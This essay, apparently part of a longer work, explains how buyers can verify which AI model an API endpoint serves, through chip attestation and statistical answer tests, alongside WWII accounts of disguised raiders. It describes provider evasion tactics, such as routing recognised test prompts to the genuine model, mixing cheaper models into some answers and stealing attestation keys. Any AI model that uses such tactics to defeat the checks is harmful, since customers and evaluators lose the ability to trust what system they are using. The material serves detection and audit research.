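An impostor can also forward the challenge to the true holder. The real *Straat Malakka* would not have helped *Kormoran* answer, but a reseller of AI models can buy access to the real model. If OpenAI's servers signed random numbers on request, the reseller could forward each customer's challenge to OpenAI, return a valid signature, and then answer the customer's questions with GLM-4-9B. To prevent this, the signature has to cover either the answer or the connection that carries it.

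Even then, the customer would learn only that OpenAI's key signed the answer, not which model produced it. Attestation deals with this by putting the key inside the chip.

### How a server attests to its model

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Intel and AMD make central processors with this feature. Nvidia has extended it to the graphics chips that do most of the computation for AI models, starting with its Hopper generation.

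Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, built a demonstration server that runs a small Llama model, whose weights Meta publishes, in such an environment. The process works roughly as follows:

1. **Measure the software.** As the machine starts, the processor hashes the core of the operating system and its start-up settings. A small program included in that measurement then checks everything on the disk, including the program that runs the model.
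2. **Measure the weights.** The program that runs the model hashes the weights and checks that the result is the one expected for that model's name.
3. **Create a key for the connection.** The program generates a new pair of keys inside the protected area. The private key stays there.
4. **Sign a report.** The processor signs its measurements with another key, which is bound to the chip itself. The manufacturer's certificates vouch for this key.
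5. **Compare.** The user checks the signature and compares the measurements with published values. The user then encrypts the connection so that only the program in the protected area can read it.

The weights can remain secret, but the program that runs the model needs to be open source, because someone has to read the code and confirm that it hashes the weights and doesn't send requests elsewhere. Anyone can then build the program from that code, work out the measurement it should produce, and compare it with the one in the report.

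A report without a fresh random number could be a replay of an old one. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the person checking supplies a random number for each signed statement. The server hashes the weights once, when it starts, and reuses that hash for every answer, since hashing a large model each time would be slow. A final statement links the model, the user's input, the system prompt and the answer.

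That statement comes closest in this comparison to covering all four claims in "This is GPT-5". The hash covers the version and the numerical precision, since compressing a model changes its hash. Including the system prompt covers another important part of the configuration, and including the answer shows that this system produced it. Other settings, such as safeguards that run on a separate machine, would need their own measurements.

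Unlike Detmers, who could have sent any secret call sign he knew, the chip signs only what it has measured. A provider that loads GLM-4-9B gets a genuine signature on that model's hash. Attestation therefore verifies what is on the machine as well as authenticating the machine.

Attestation can also avoid *Sydney*'s mistake of making its challenge too late, at one mile, because the user's software can finish the check before it sends anything. For example, a hospital's software could refuse to send patient records to a server until the measurements match.

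### What it costs and who offers it

The protection slows a server down slightly, mainly because the machine has to encrypt data moving between its chips. Cai and colleagues measured this on one Nvidia H100:

| Requests at once | Measure | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tokens per second | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| 64 | Tokens per second | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |
| 1 | Wait for first token | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
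| 64 | Wait for first token | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |

A commercial provider serves many customers at once and charges by the token (a word or part of a word), so the 2.9 per cent loss is probably the most relevant figure.

Newer and larger systems show similar results. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5 per cent of its speed on four chips and about 3 per cent on eight. The loss reached 30 to 40 per cent with unsuitable software settings.

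The large losses occur because each command sent to the graphics chip takes about 12 microseconds longer when it travels through an encrypted channel. Calculations on the chip itself run as fast as before. A test program that imitates a language model sends about 181 commands for each step of an answer. Sending them one at a time made the protected version 2.41 times slower. When the program recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as one command, the protected version took only 4 per cent longer.

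Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they have an interest in showing that the slowdown is small. They also assumed the security held and did not measure how long attestation itself takes. Still, Cai and colleagues independently found a similar slowdown, so speed no longer seems a strong reason for providers to refuse.

Few providers offer attestation to let customers verify which model is running. The best-known services that use it, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute, are designed mainly to protect users' data from the company running the servers. Some smaller companies, such as Tinfoil, sell attested access to models whose weights are public. The largest gap is in paid access to the leading private models. *Beyond Training* found no documentation that Anthropic or OpenAI ran models for customers on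 hardware of this kind.

Providers also have reasons to hesitate before offering attestation. They would have to publish the software that runs their models, or at least let outsiders inspect it, and that software may contain valuable engineering. They would also have to publish new measurements every time they changed it. A provider that swaps models to save money has an even stronger reason not to offer attestation, but so few providers offer it that outsiders cannot tell these providers from the rest.

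### Attacks by the owner of the machine

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip's manufacturer. This works only if the provider can't get at the chip's secrets, but the provider often keeps the chip in its own building.

In 2025 several academic teams published attacks that need physical access to a server. They placed inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory, and recorded or manipulated the encrypted data passing between the two. Some teams recovered the key that signs attestation reports. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks to be outside the scope of their protection.

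Someone who stole a signing key, like someone who captured a code book, could answer challenges meant for the true holder. The thief could sign a report that GPT-5 was running on a machine that had never held the model. Using random numbers in the challenges would not prevent this, because the thief could sign each new number too. The forgery would work until the manufacturer discovered the theft and cancelled the key's certificate.

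*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) leaves physical attacks out of its security analysis but notes that cheap ones affect where it is safe to host a protected system. An attestation report from a server in a large cloud company's data centre seems fairly trustworthy if the seller only rents the server and can't open the case. The same report from a server in an anonymous reseller's office is worth much less, because the reseller has a motive to cheat and as much time with the hardware as it needs.

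### What a valid report leaves open

Even with perfect hardware, a matching hash shows only that the loaded weights are the ones somebody published a hash for. If the weights are public, anyone can download them, test them and calculate the hash. With a private model, the customer has to trust the developer about what the hash refers to. Imamura explains that the customer knows something with this hash is running, but not what it is or how it behaves.

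A developer could exploit this by sending one version of a model to safety evaluators and publishing the hash of another, less cautious version. Every customer's check would succeed, even though nobody outside the company had evaluated the model they were using.

An evaluator can partly solve this problem, without the developer revealing anything, by testing the model on an attested server and publishing the hash with the results. A customer who later sees the same hash knows that the weights are the ones the evaluator tested. Cai and colleagues suggest a similar check for private models, in which users confirm that a model's name always goes with the same hash. A hospital could do this by recording the hash during its own trials.

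Imamura's proposal goes further by running the tests inside a protected environment. The chip would then sign a statement that weights with a particular hash produced certain results on a specific set of tests. The tests would have to be public so that customers could judge them, but the weights could stay secret. Imamura built a small prototype that scans Python code for security flaws. The design allows for AI weights, but the prototype did not test a language model.

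A developer could still run many tests and publish only the flattering results. Imamura therefore recommends that customers decide in advance which tests they require. Two products could also share the same weights, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 may do. A test result would then apply to both only if the signed statement also covered their safeguards.

A request may still never reach the attested server. A provider could run one attested machine for anyone who asks for a report and a hundred cheaper ones for everyone else. Encrypting each connection with the key from the report prevents this for customers who connect directly, because the cheaper machines can't read their messages. Customers who skip the check, or make it only once and then open ordinary connections, get no protection.

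Many people reach an AI model through another company instead of connecting to it directly. A patient using a medical chatbot connects to the chatbot's company, which then decides where to send the question. The company may have checked an attested GPT-5 server that morning but be sending the patient's question to GLM-4-9B. The patient could detect this only if each answer came with a signed statement covering the question and the answer, the patient's own device checked that statement, and the company passed on the question and answer unchanged. Chatbots routinely add instructions to a question before sending it and edit the answer afterwards, so even an honest company's answers would often fail the check.

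## Recognising a ship by its outline and a model by its answers

A warship's crew could also judge an unfamiliar ship by its shape. *Leander*'s crew noticed that the raider *Ramb I* resembled a class of Italian banana freighters and had a gun near the bow. According to the Admiralty, they went to action stations before the raider had raised a flag. An outline that doesn't fit the claimed name is good evidence of a disguise, but a matching outline is much weaker evidence that the name is true, because shipyards often build several ships to the same design.

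The German raider *Atlantis* captured the *Speybank*, a ship of the British Bank Line, on 31 January 1941. The German navy turned it into a minelayer and renamed it *Doggerbank*. In March 1942 it passed *Durban* while posing as the *Levernbank*, another Bank Line ship with a matching outline. Warshipsresearch's *German cargo ship Speybank 1926-1941 (Doggerbank 1941)* (2025) lists both the *Levernbank* and the *Inverbank* among the ships similar to the *Speybank*.

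*The Auxiliary German Minelayer Doggerbank* gives the German side. After wishing *Durban* good night, the captain, Schneidewind, decided to lay his last 16 prepared mines quickly and leave the area. The next day he met the armed merchant cruiser *Cheshire*. He first tried to outrun it, then turned round and passed it on the opposite course. In this account he used the name *Levernbank* again, but the Admiralty recorded it as *Inverbank*. Either name would have fitted the ship's outline, and *Cheshire* let the ship go because it looked like a genuine Bank Line vessel.

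The Admiralty thought the same ship might have deceived both cruisers, but had no proof. One difficulty was that, by the Admiralty's reckoning, the ship would have had to average 16 knots to cover 258 miles overnight, and the *Speybank* was a 12-knot ship. But the position printed for the first meeting is on dry land, north of Cape Agulhas. If the latitude is a misprint and should be one degree further south, the distance falls to about 198 miles and the speed to just over 12 knots, which the *Speybank* could probably have managed.

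In March 1943 a German submarine torpedoed the *Doggerbank* by mistake, killing 364 men, so its British outline may have misled both sides.

AI models come in families too. A developer may train several sizes of a model on nearly the same data and replace each with a similar version a few months later, and anyone with the weights can make compressed copies. A provider who wants to save money without losing customers has good reason to substitute one of these relatives, because its answers will look familiar. A test based on answers therefore has to distinguish a model even from its closest relatives.

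### Comparing two sets of answers

A single answer reveals little about which model is running, because most services choose words partly at random, so even the right model answers the same question differently each time. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) therefore compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the endpoint and one from a reference copy of the model that the buyer trusts. For Meta's Llama models, the buyer can create this reference by downloading the weights and running them.

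The null hypothesis is that the endpoint and the reference give every possible answer equally often. The test rejects this hypothesis if the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. To measure the difference, it uses a quantity called the Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average match within the reference's answers + average match within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

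The "match" between two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions where they have the same character. If the endpoint runs the right model, its answers should resemble the reference answers as much as they resemble each other, and the MMD should be close to zero.

Suppose the prompt asks for a three-letter animal. The reference answers "cat", "cat" and "rat", and the endpoint answers "dog", "dog" and "cat". "Cat" and "rat" match in two positions, and "dog" matches neither of them anywhere. The average match is 2.33 within the reference's answers, 1 within the endpoint's, and 0.89 between the two sets:

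MMD = 2.33 + 1 − 2 × 0.89 = 1.56

Shuffling the answers is one way to test whether 1.56 is large. There are ten ways to divide these six answers into two groups of three, and four of them give an MMD of at least 1.56. A difference this large would often arise by chance, so the buyer needs more answers before drawing any conclusion.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten answers to each. They set the test to raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. Its median power (the chance that it detects a real difference) was 77.4 per cent against compressed models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern added to the text. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. It did so even when the examples were computer code, so a small change to the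 weights seems to affect answers on unrelated subjects.

These figures come from comparing tokens. A paid service often returns only finished text, and comparing it character by character is harder. The table shows the test's power for character comparisons when the claimed model is Llama 3.1 8B (about 8 billion weights).

| What the endpoint really runs | Chance that the test detects it |
|---|---|
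| GPT-4o-mini, from another developer | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, the previous version | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, the larger version | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a watermark | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 8 bits | 7% |

Related models are harder to tell apart, even when one is almost nine times the size of the other. The test can barely detect the 8-bit copy, because it flags the copy about as often as it would flag the genuine model, which is 5 per cent of the time.

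### Eleven Llama endpoints that differed

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested four Llama models at 31 endpoints run by nine commercial providers. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent and compared each endpoint with two references, one at full precision and one at 16 bits. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both. Even so, 11 of the 31 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

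Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On the Wikipedia prompts, its Llama 3 8B's answers differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Perplexity's answers also varied less than the reference's, so different sampling settings could partly explain the result, and it doesn't prove that Perplexity was running a different model.

A pass is also hard to interpret. Together.ai passed every test although it disclosed that it compressed its models, perhaps because the test can barely detect 8-bit compression. (Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together.ai. The paper discloses this and says that the company did not see the results before publication.) The test therefore seems better at finding endpoints that need an explanation than at certifying the rest.

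### Recognising a model from a list

Gao and colleagues' test checks whether a model is the one the customer paid for. LLMmap, which Zhang and colleagues used on shadow APIs, tries to name the model, much as a lookout might search a book of silhouettes to name a ship. It sends eight specially written queries and compares the answers with those of 42 known model versions. If the right model is missing, LLMmap may pick the closest match, like a lookout with an incomplete book. A dishonest provider could also learn to recognise the queries.

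Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, replaced the special queries with trivial ones, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. When asked 30 times, Qwen3-Max said 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly said 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner asked ten questions about numbers, letters, words, colours, animals, cities and coin flips, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The 40 sets of answers make up a model's fingerprint.

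Bruckner compared fingerprints using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two models give every answer at the same rate and 1 if they have no answers in common. For example, if one model always gives 42 and the other gives 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the divergence is about 0.31. The distance between two fingerprints is the average divergence over all 40 sets.

Bruckner collected 326,047 responses from 165 models for $34.44. Two halves of the same model's answers had a median distance of 0.140, compared with 0.463 for different models. If the buyer sets the distance for rejecting an endpoint so that the two error rates are equal, the test wrongly rejects 7.3 per cent of genuine models and accepts 7.3 per cent of impostors. With only eight of the 40 sets, or roughly 120 queries, both rates rise to 10.6 per cent. This shorter test is too inaccurate to prove fraud, but it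 is cheap enough to run every day.

The fingerprints can also help identify a model's family. Assigning a model to the same family as the model with the closest fingerprint was right 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.4 per cent for guessing. Palmyra X5, which the vendor Writer marketed as its own model, had a fingerprint 0.141 from that of an open-weight Qwen model, about the typical distance between two samples of one model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and does not accuse Writer of anything.

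The method's one large gap is models that always reason before answering. Bruckner excluded them because their first visible word comes after hidden text that the test can't control. Buyers of the most expensive models would therefore often need another method.

### Replacing only some of the answers

A provider can substitute another model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues, who built the attested server described earlier, also tested software methods against providers trying to evade them. They compared statistical tests of the answers, including Gao and colleagues' test, with benchmark scores and with log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token. The evasion tactics included using a compressed model, randomly sending some requests to a cheaper model, and recognising benchmark questions and sending them to the real model.

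Cai and colleagues concluded that methods using only text could not reliably detect small changes to a model or catch providers trying to evade the tests. Log probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many services don't supply them. Even an honest provider's log probabilities may vary slightly with its hardware and software, so a buyer can't demand an exact match. The researchers therefore turned to attestation.

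Mixing works so well because MMD is a squared distance. If a provider replaces a share *s* of the answers, the difference between the endpoint and the reference shrinks to *s* times its full size, and the MMD shrinks to *s*² times its full size. Replacing half the answers leaves a quarter of the signal, and replacing one in ten leaves 1 per cent.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this by examining answers one at a time. If a cheaper model writes 20 of 200 answers, the average barely moves, but some of those 20 may look very strange for the claimed model. The test runs as follows:

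1. **Collect answers.** The buyer sends 200 ordinary prompts, each of them once.
2. **Score each answer.** The buyer runs the claimed model and calculates how surprising it finds the answer. A token's surprise is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave it.
3. **Adjust the temperature.** Temperature is the main setting for randomness, and honest providers choose different values. The test finds the value at which the scores of all 200 answers come closest to cancelling out.
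4. **Count the outliers.** It counts the answers that are still far more surprising than they should be.

The score in the second step is:

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Suppose answers from the claimed model have an expected surprise of 40, with a standard deviation of 6. An answer with a surprise of 64 is four standard deviations above that, so it scores 4. The test counts every answer that scores above 3.

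Genuine answers occasionally score above 3 too. Mei and colleagues therefore ran the claimed model themselves in 16 to 19 configurations that an honest provider might use. For each one they found a count of outliers that honest audits exceed at most 5 per cent of the time, and used the highest of these counts as the threshold. With short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, for example, an endpoint fails if more than seven of its 200 answers are outliers.

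They tried the test on 26 endpoints that appeared honest, run by independent providers whose exact settings they didn't know. The false-alarm rate was no higher than 6.9 per cent on any of them. To simulate cheating, they replaced some genuine answers with real answers from cheaper models. With one answer in ten replaced, the test detected the cheating at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When they adapted Gao and colleagues' test to allow for the same range of honest configurations, it detected none of this cheating in the settings where they compared the two tests.

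The three weak results all involved the previous version of the claimed model. The table shows the power for Qwen3.8-27B with one answer in ten replaced.

| Substitute | Relation to the claimed model | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Another developer's model | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Smaller model in the same series | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Related model with a different design | 73% | 100% |
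| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | Previous version | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | Previous version | 42% | 0% |

In the last case, the test's statistical power on long answers stayed at or below 7 per cent even when Mei and colleagues replaced a quarter of the answers and doubled the number of requests. Like the *Speybank*, the previous version passed for the real thing. It was the same size as the new version and came from the same developer.

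### How much an alarm should worry a buyer

The rule used earlier for silent ships also applies to alarms. Suppose one endpoint in 20 replaces a tenth of its answers. Taking a power of 69 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 6.9 per cent, an alarm is ten times as likely from a cheat as from an honest provider:

odds after an alarm = 1/19 × (0.69 / 0.069) = 10/19

If the test raises an alarm, the chance that the provider is cheating rises from 5 per cent to about 35 per cent, which would justify investigating the provider but not suing it. If the test raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 1.7 per cent.

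The 35 per cent figure is rather pessimistic, because it uses the 6.9 per cent false-alarm rate of the worst of the 26 endpoints. That endpoint was tested on long answers by Google's Gemma model. For such answers, the false-alarm rate averaged 0.9 per cent over nine endpoints, and the test caught every substitute almost every time. With those figures, an alarm would mean about an 85 per cent chance of cheating. The result also depends on how common cheating is assumed to be. Among resellers like those in the shadow API study, where 11 of 24 endpoints failed identification, the chance would be about 89 per cent even with the pessimistic figures.

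A buyer can also repeat the test with new prompts. Under the original assumptions, a second alarm would raise the chance from 35 to 84 per cent. But this holds only if false alarms occur at random, and an endpoint running the advertised model in an unusual configuration may fail every time.

### Honest providers that fail the test

Mei and colleagues found an endpoint like that. Its provider disclosed that it added its own system prompt, so they had left it out of the 26 honest endpoints. The test flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. The test would also have falsely flagged the developer's own Qwen endpoint in 27 per cent of audits with short answers if they hadn't allowed for a common setting that discourages repetition.

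In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often hidden system prompts cause false accusations. They kept the weights of five small models unchanged. In each trial they added a single blank space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions, then checked whether four tests still recognised the model.

| Test | What it compares | False accusations in 15 trials |
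|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | Characters or tokens in the answers | 10 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | How likely the reference model finds the answers | 8 |
| LLMmap, adapted | The general content of the answers | 3 |
| AgentProv | Which tool the model chooses | 1 |

The blank space alone made Gao and colleagues' test reject three of the five models.

AgentProv does better because it ignores the wording of a model's answers and records which tools the model picks. Many models can now use tools, such as a calendar or an email program. Each question offers several tools that would do the job equally well, and each model has its own preferences among them, apparently as a result of training. The test asks 20 such questions 50 times each, shuffling the order of the tools, and compares how often the endpoint and the reference pick each one. A full audit costs less than a dollar.

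In a separate comparison of 36 models, AgentProv told apart all 630 possible pairs, as did the two text-based tests that Wang and colleagues tried on them. AgentProv's advantage is therefore that it makes fewer false accusations, but the evidence for this is still thin. One false accusation in 15 trials is a rate of 7 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 30 per cent.

Whether these accusations are false depends on what the seller promised. If the seller promised GPT-5 and nothing more, adding a system prompt doesn't break the promise. If the seller also promised a particular configuration, the alarm is correct, and AgentProv's tolerance is a weakness.

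The bill can help the buyer tell the two kinds of change apart. Providers usually report how many tokens a request contained, because they charge by the token. If the buyer sent 40 and the provider reports 65, the provider has probably added 25 tokens of its own. Wang and colleagues checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter this way and found that 44 per cent departed from the model's official format. They then ran three tests on nine endpoints. Gao and colleagues' test rejected eight, including all five with signs of a hidden prompt. AgentProv rejected two, and nobody outside the providers knows which of the tests' verdicts were right.

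Bruckner also found large differences between providers that said they were running the same model. Ten of 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5 per cent of pairs of different models. That is a fairly low threshold, since those closest pairs may include closely related models. The widest gap, 0.716 between Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail, is harder to dismiss because it far exceeds the typical difference between two different models. At least one of the two providers was probably doing something unusual, but it isn't possible to tell which one or why from the fingerprints alone.

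### Providers that recognise the test

Fixed queries are the easiest for a dishonest provider to recognise and send to the real model, particularly once they have been published. Providers also already have software that detects repeated queries. In Bruckner's survey, 13.4 per cent of requests triggered the providers' prompt caches, which save work by detecting text that a server has recently processed, though the caches didn't distort the answers.

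As a defence, Bruckner proposes rewording the questions and mixing them with normal traffic. This seems sensible, since people ask chatbots for random numbers, but Bruckner hasn't yet tested whether rewording a question changes the answers a model gives most often. API-TAIL's prompts need less disguise because they are real conversations, programming questions and mathematics problems, and each is sent only once.

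A provider could also teach the cheaper model to imitate the expensive one. Wang and colleagues told a small OpenAI model in its system prompt how the larger one chooses tools, but this didn't help it pass. They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on a larger one's choices in 48 test questions, and it passed on those questions but failed on 12 new ones. An auditor who keeps some questions secret and replaces them regularly should therefore catch this kind of imitation.

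Secret questions don't help against a provider that mixes models at random, because it never needs to recognise a test. When Wang and colleagues mixed answers from GPT-5.4 with answers from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, AgentProv accepted the mixture once 40 per cent of the answers came from the real model. Wang and colleagues argue that this limits the benefit of cheating, but a reseller that answered the other 60 per cent with the small model would still save a lot of money.

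API-TAIL is the obvious remedy for mixing, but it requires the weights, and outsiders don't have GPT-5.4's.

### Models that outsiders can't run

For a closed model such as GPT-5, the only trustworthy reference is the developer's own endpoint, which is good enough for testing resellers. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the same models bought directly from OpenAI, and all nine matched. A buyer could run the same test on a shadow API if OpenAI sells to somebody the buyer trusts. But many customers of shadow APIs presumably live in countries where OpenAI doesn't sell, and there the reference may be as hard to get as the model.

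Nobody outside OpenAI can use this method to check OpenAI. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing an endpoint's answers with its earlier ones. A hospital could save a few hundred answers when it approves a model and repeat the prompts each month. This would reveal many changes, but it wouldn't show what had changed or whether the original model was the one advertised.

Log probabilities may offer a way round the missing reference. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* explains that a model's log probabilities always lie on an ellipse determined by its weights. Anyone who knows the ellipse can check an answer against it without the full weights or the prompt, and someone without direct access to the weights can't practically produce log probabilities that fit. But the checker has to get the ellipse first, and the researchers tried extracting it only from small models, so buyers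 of a large closed model would probably depend on the developer to publish it. The endpoint would also have to return log probabilities, and many don't.

Much finer checks are possible with the provider's help. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) present a test that allows for the small numerical differences between honest servers. It detects 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output, about the length of a long paragraph. A second version needs only two tokens, but the provider must also send a compressed record of the model's internal calculations.

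## Checking the claim against a record the claimant does not control

A raider's crew could copy another ship's name, signal letters and outline, but they couldn't control where the real ship was. Allied naval authorities tracked merchant ships' movements and often knew its rough location. A captain who doubted a stranger's name could ask the authorities ashore by radio, and the stranger's crew couldn't change the answer.

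### Two cruisers, one question

*Cornwall*'s captain had a good opportunity to ask about a ship's identity on 8 May 1941, when he was hunting *Pinguin*, a raider posing as the *Tamerlane*. The day before, the British ship *British Emperor* had reported a raider about 500 miles from *Cornwall*. At 7.07 a.m. one of *Cornwall*'s search aircraft found a merchant ship 65 miles to the west. Its crew kept radio silence and reported the sighting only when they returned, almost an hour later. By 12.23 p.m. a second flight had given the captain the ship's signal letters, but the *Tamerlane* wasn't on his list of expected ships.

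*Cornwall*'s captain had almost five hours before the shooting started, but he didn't ask Vice-Admiral Leatham, who commanded the station. According to the Admiralty, Leatham could have told him that no friendly merchant ship was anywhere near. The Admiralty thought the captain had worried too much that the raider would pick up his radio signals and locate his ship. Although he had no way of knowing it, radio silence probably protected very little. The Germans later claimed to have seen *Cornwall* during the night against the setting moon, and they had also detected one of its aircraft, probably by radar.

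*Cornwall*'s captain still thought the ship might be a friendly neutral, so he let the distance fall to 10,500 yards, although he had meant to stay beyond 12,000. Just as *Pinguin* opened fire, an electrical fault left *Cornwall*'s main guns pointing the wrong way for about three minutes. *Cornwall* sank the raider anyway, but the Admiralty thought the captain's mistake could easily have let it escape.

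Captain Oliver of the cruiser *Devonshire* handled a similar encounter differently. On 22 November 1941, three days after the loss of *Sydney*, his aircraft found a merchant ship in the South Atlantic. He sent the aircraft back with photographs of known German raiders. In his report, printed in The London Gazette's *Actions Against Raiders* (1948), he wrote that the ship closely matched published descriptions of one raider, except for fittings that a crew could remove. One of the descriptions had appeared in the American magazine *Life*. He stayed between 12,000 and 18,000 yards away and changed course often to make a torpedo attack difficult. The ship's crew ignored his request for identification and avoided giving him a clear view of the stern.

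At 8.37 a.m. Oliver fired to either side of the ship, hoping that its crew would shoot back or abandon it. Instead they sent a distress call, saying that a warship was attacking the *Polyphemus*. The call wrongly repeated the letter R in groups of three instead of four and left out the ship's signal letters. But the real *Polyphemus*, a British ship, looked similar. Oliver's latest information was that it had been at Bilbao in Spain on 21 September, so it could have reached the South Atlantic by then.

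At 9.05 Oliver asked Vice-Admiral Willis, the commander-in-chief for the South Atlantic, whether this was the real *Polyphemus*. He also asked his aircraft's crew to look at the ship's stern. They replied at 9.31 that the stern was the wrong shape for the *Polyphemus*. Three minutes later Willis answered "No, repetition No", and at 9.35 Oliver opened fire. The ship was the raider *Atlantis*, which sank at 10.16 without firing back.

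The answer took 29 minutes. Oliver could wait that long because he had kept his distance, whereas *Sydney*'s captain, a mile from *Kormoran*, could not have. The stern alone might have been enough to identify the ship as an enemy, but a mistake would have meant shelling a British crew, so a second, independent piece of evidence was worth waiting half an hour for.

### What the shore authorities knew

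On 16 December 1941 the Admiralty sent out an analysis of the *Cornwall*, *Sydney* and *Devonshire* encounters. It concluded that none of the three disguises should have deceived a captain who trusted "the negative intelligence", meaning that nobody had told him to expect the ship. The table adds two later cases.

| Warship and date | Name the stranger used | Where the real ship was | Did the captain ask? |
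|---|---|---|---|
| *Cornwall*, 8 May 1941 | *Tamerlane* | Outside the command's area | No |
| *Sydney*, 19 November 1941 | *Straat Malakka* | Had left Beira, in East Africa, that day | No |
| *Devonshire*, 22 November 1941 | *Polyphemus* | New York | Yes |
| *Cheshire*, 14 March 1942 | *Inverbank* | Between Montevideo and Freetown | No |
| *Pretoria Castle*, 26 April 1942 | *Anglo-Canadian* | Had reached Bombay a week earlier | Yes, but late |

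When *Sydney* met *Kormoran* posing as the *Straat Malakka* off Western Australia, the real *Straat Malakka* was on the far side of the Indian Ocean. If Captain Burnett had kept a safe distance while he checked where the real ship was, a correct answer would have exposed *Kormoran* without any need for secret call signs.

The captain of *Pretoria Castle* checked a steamer's identity too late to catch it. One of his aircraft found the steamer in mid-Atlantic at 8.43 a.m. and noted its signal letters, but ran out of fuel on the way back, so the observer couldn't report them until 12.10 p.m. The letters belonged to the *Anglo-Canadian*, which wasn't on the captain's plot of shipping. He set off to intercept the steamer but didn't ask about the name until 5.45 p.m. The reply showed that the *Anglo-Canadian* had been in Bombay a week earlier. No merchant ship could have reached the mid-Atlantic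 from there in that time, so the steamer had to be a different ship, but by then he had lost it and he never found it again.

The Admiralty's conclusion is a little unfair to the captains, because it relies on hindsight. Their lists often left out genuine Allied ships, and some entries had misspelt or outdated names. If one honest ship in five was missing from the list, and ten in every 1,000 unidentified ships were raiders, an unlisted ship would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of being a raider. A captain who suspected every unlisted ship would have suspected about 200 innocent ships in every 1,000 he met.

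Asking the shore authorities was better than consulting the list, because the list was a copy that started going out of date as soon as the warship sailed, while the authorities could look at newer reports. Even so, the Admiralty told its regional commanders to make sure their plotting organisations were good enough to answer.

### The check-mate system

The navy turned Oliver's improvised question into a standard procedure called the check-mate system. *Doggerbank*'s escapes off South Africa in March 1942 made the need for one more urgent. The navy introduced the system in eastern waters in October 1942 and worldwide by the middle of 1943. Its full operation is usually dated to 8 June 1943.

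The system depended on daily estimates of the position of every ocean-going merchant ship sailing outside a convoy. This took a lot of work, since Cape Town alone handled 290 Allied ships in May 1942, and Durban another 218. If the record wrongly placed a friendly ship somewhere else, a warship might sink it.

A patrolling warship or aircraft first compared the stranger with its list of expected ships, a coded description and a register of silhouettes. It could also make the secret challenge. If doubt remained, the crew sent a signal beginning "EMERGENCY CHECK", followed by the ship's code letters, its alleged name and its position. They sent this without encryption and could expect one of three replies within a few minutes:

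- **MATE TRUE:** the named ship could be there.
- **MATE FALSE:** the named ship could not be there.
- **MATE DOUBTFUL:** the patrol should investigate further.

The query helped with misspelt and outdated lists because the patrol no longer had to treat its own copy as final. It could check a name that was missing from the list, and include code letters in case the spelling was wrong. The third reply also helped because the clerks ashore didn't have to guess when their information was poor.

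MATE TRUE was the weakest proof of the three. It meant only that the claim fitted the record, so an impostor could get it by choosing the name of a ship that was nearby. To do this reliably, the raider's captain would have needed to know current Allied shipping movements. If he knew them, the silhouettes and secret challenge still gave the patrol some protection.

The finished system arrived after most of the raiders had gone, so there is little evidence of how well it worked against them. The last German disguised raider, *Michel*, left Japan in May 1943, and an American submarine sank it that October. *Devonshire*'s action is therefore better evidence for the idea than anything that happened after June 1943.

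Germany had very few merchant ships at sea in the Second World War, but its navy still struggled to keep track of them, and its poor records made it hard to tell German ships from enemy ones. In April 1942 the captain of the raider *Thor* hesitated over a ship that his aircraft had found, because it might have been the German *Doggerbank* or *Michel*, and he lost contact before he could decide. Eleven months later a German submarine sank *Doggerbank* by mistake, a long way from where the ship should have been.

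### A model has no position

If the *Polyphemus* was in New York, the ship in front of *Devonshire* was a different ship. A model can run in many places at once, so checking a claim about which model is running has to rely on some fact other than location.

The simplest replacement is a developer's list of authorised providers, which would expose most shadow APIs. But the list would show only that a provider was allowed to run GPT-5. The provider could still load a compressed copy or send some requests to a cheaper model. The list would also be useless for a model with public weights, which anyone can run without asking the developer.

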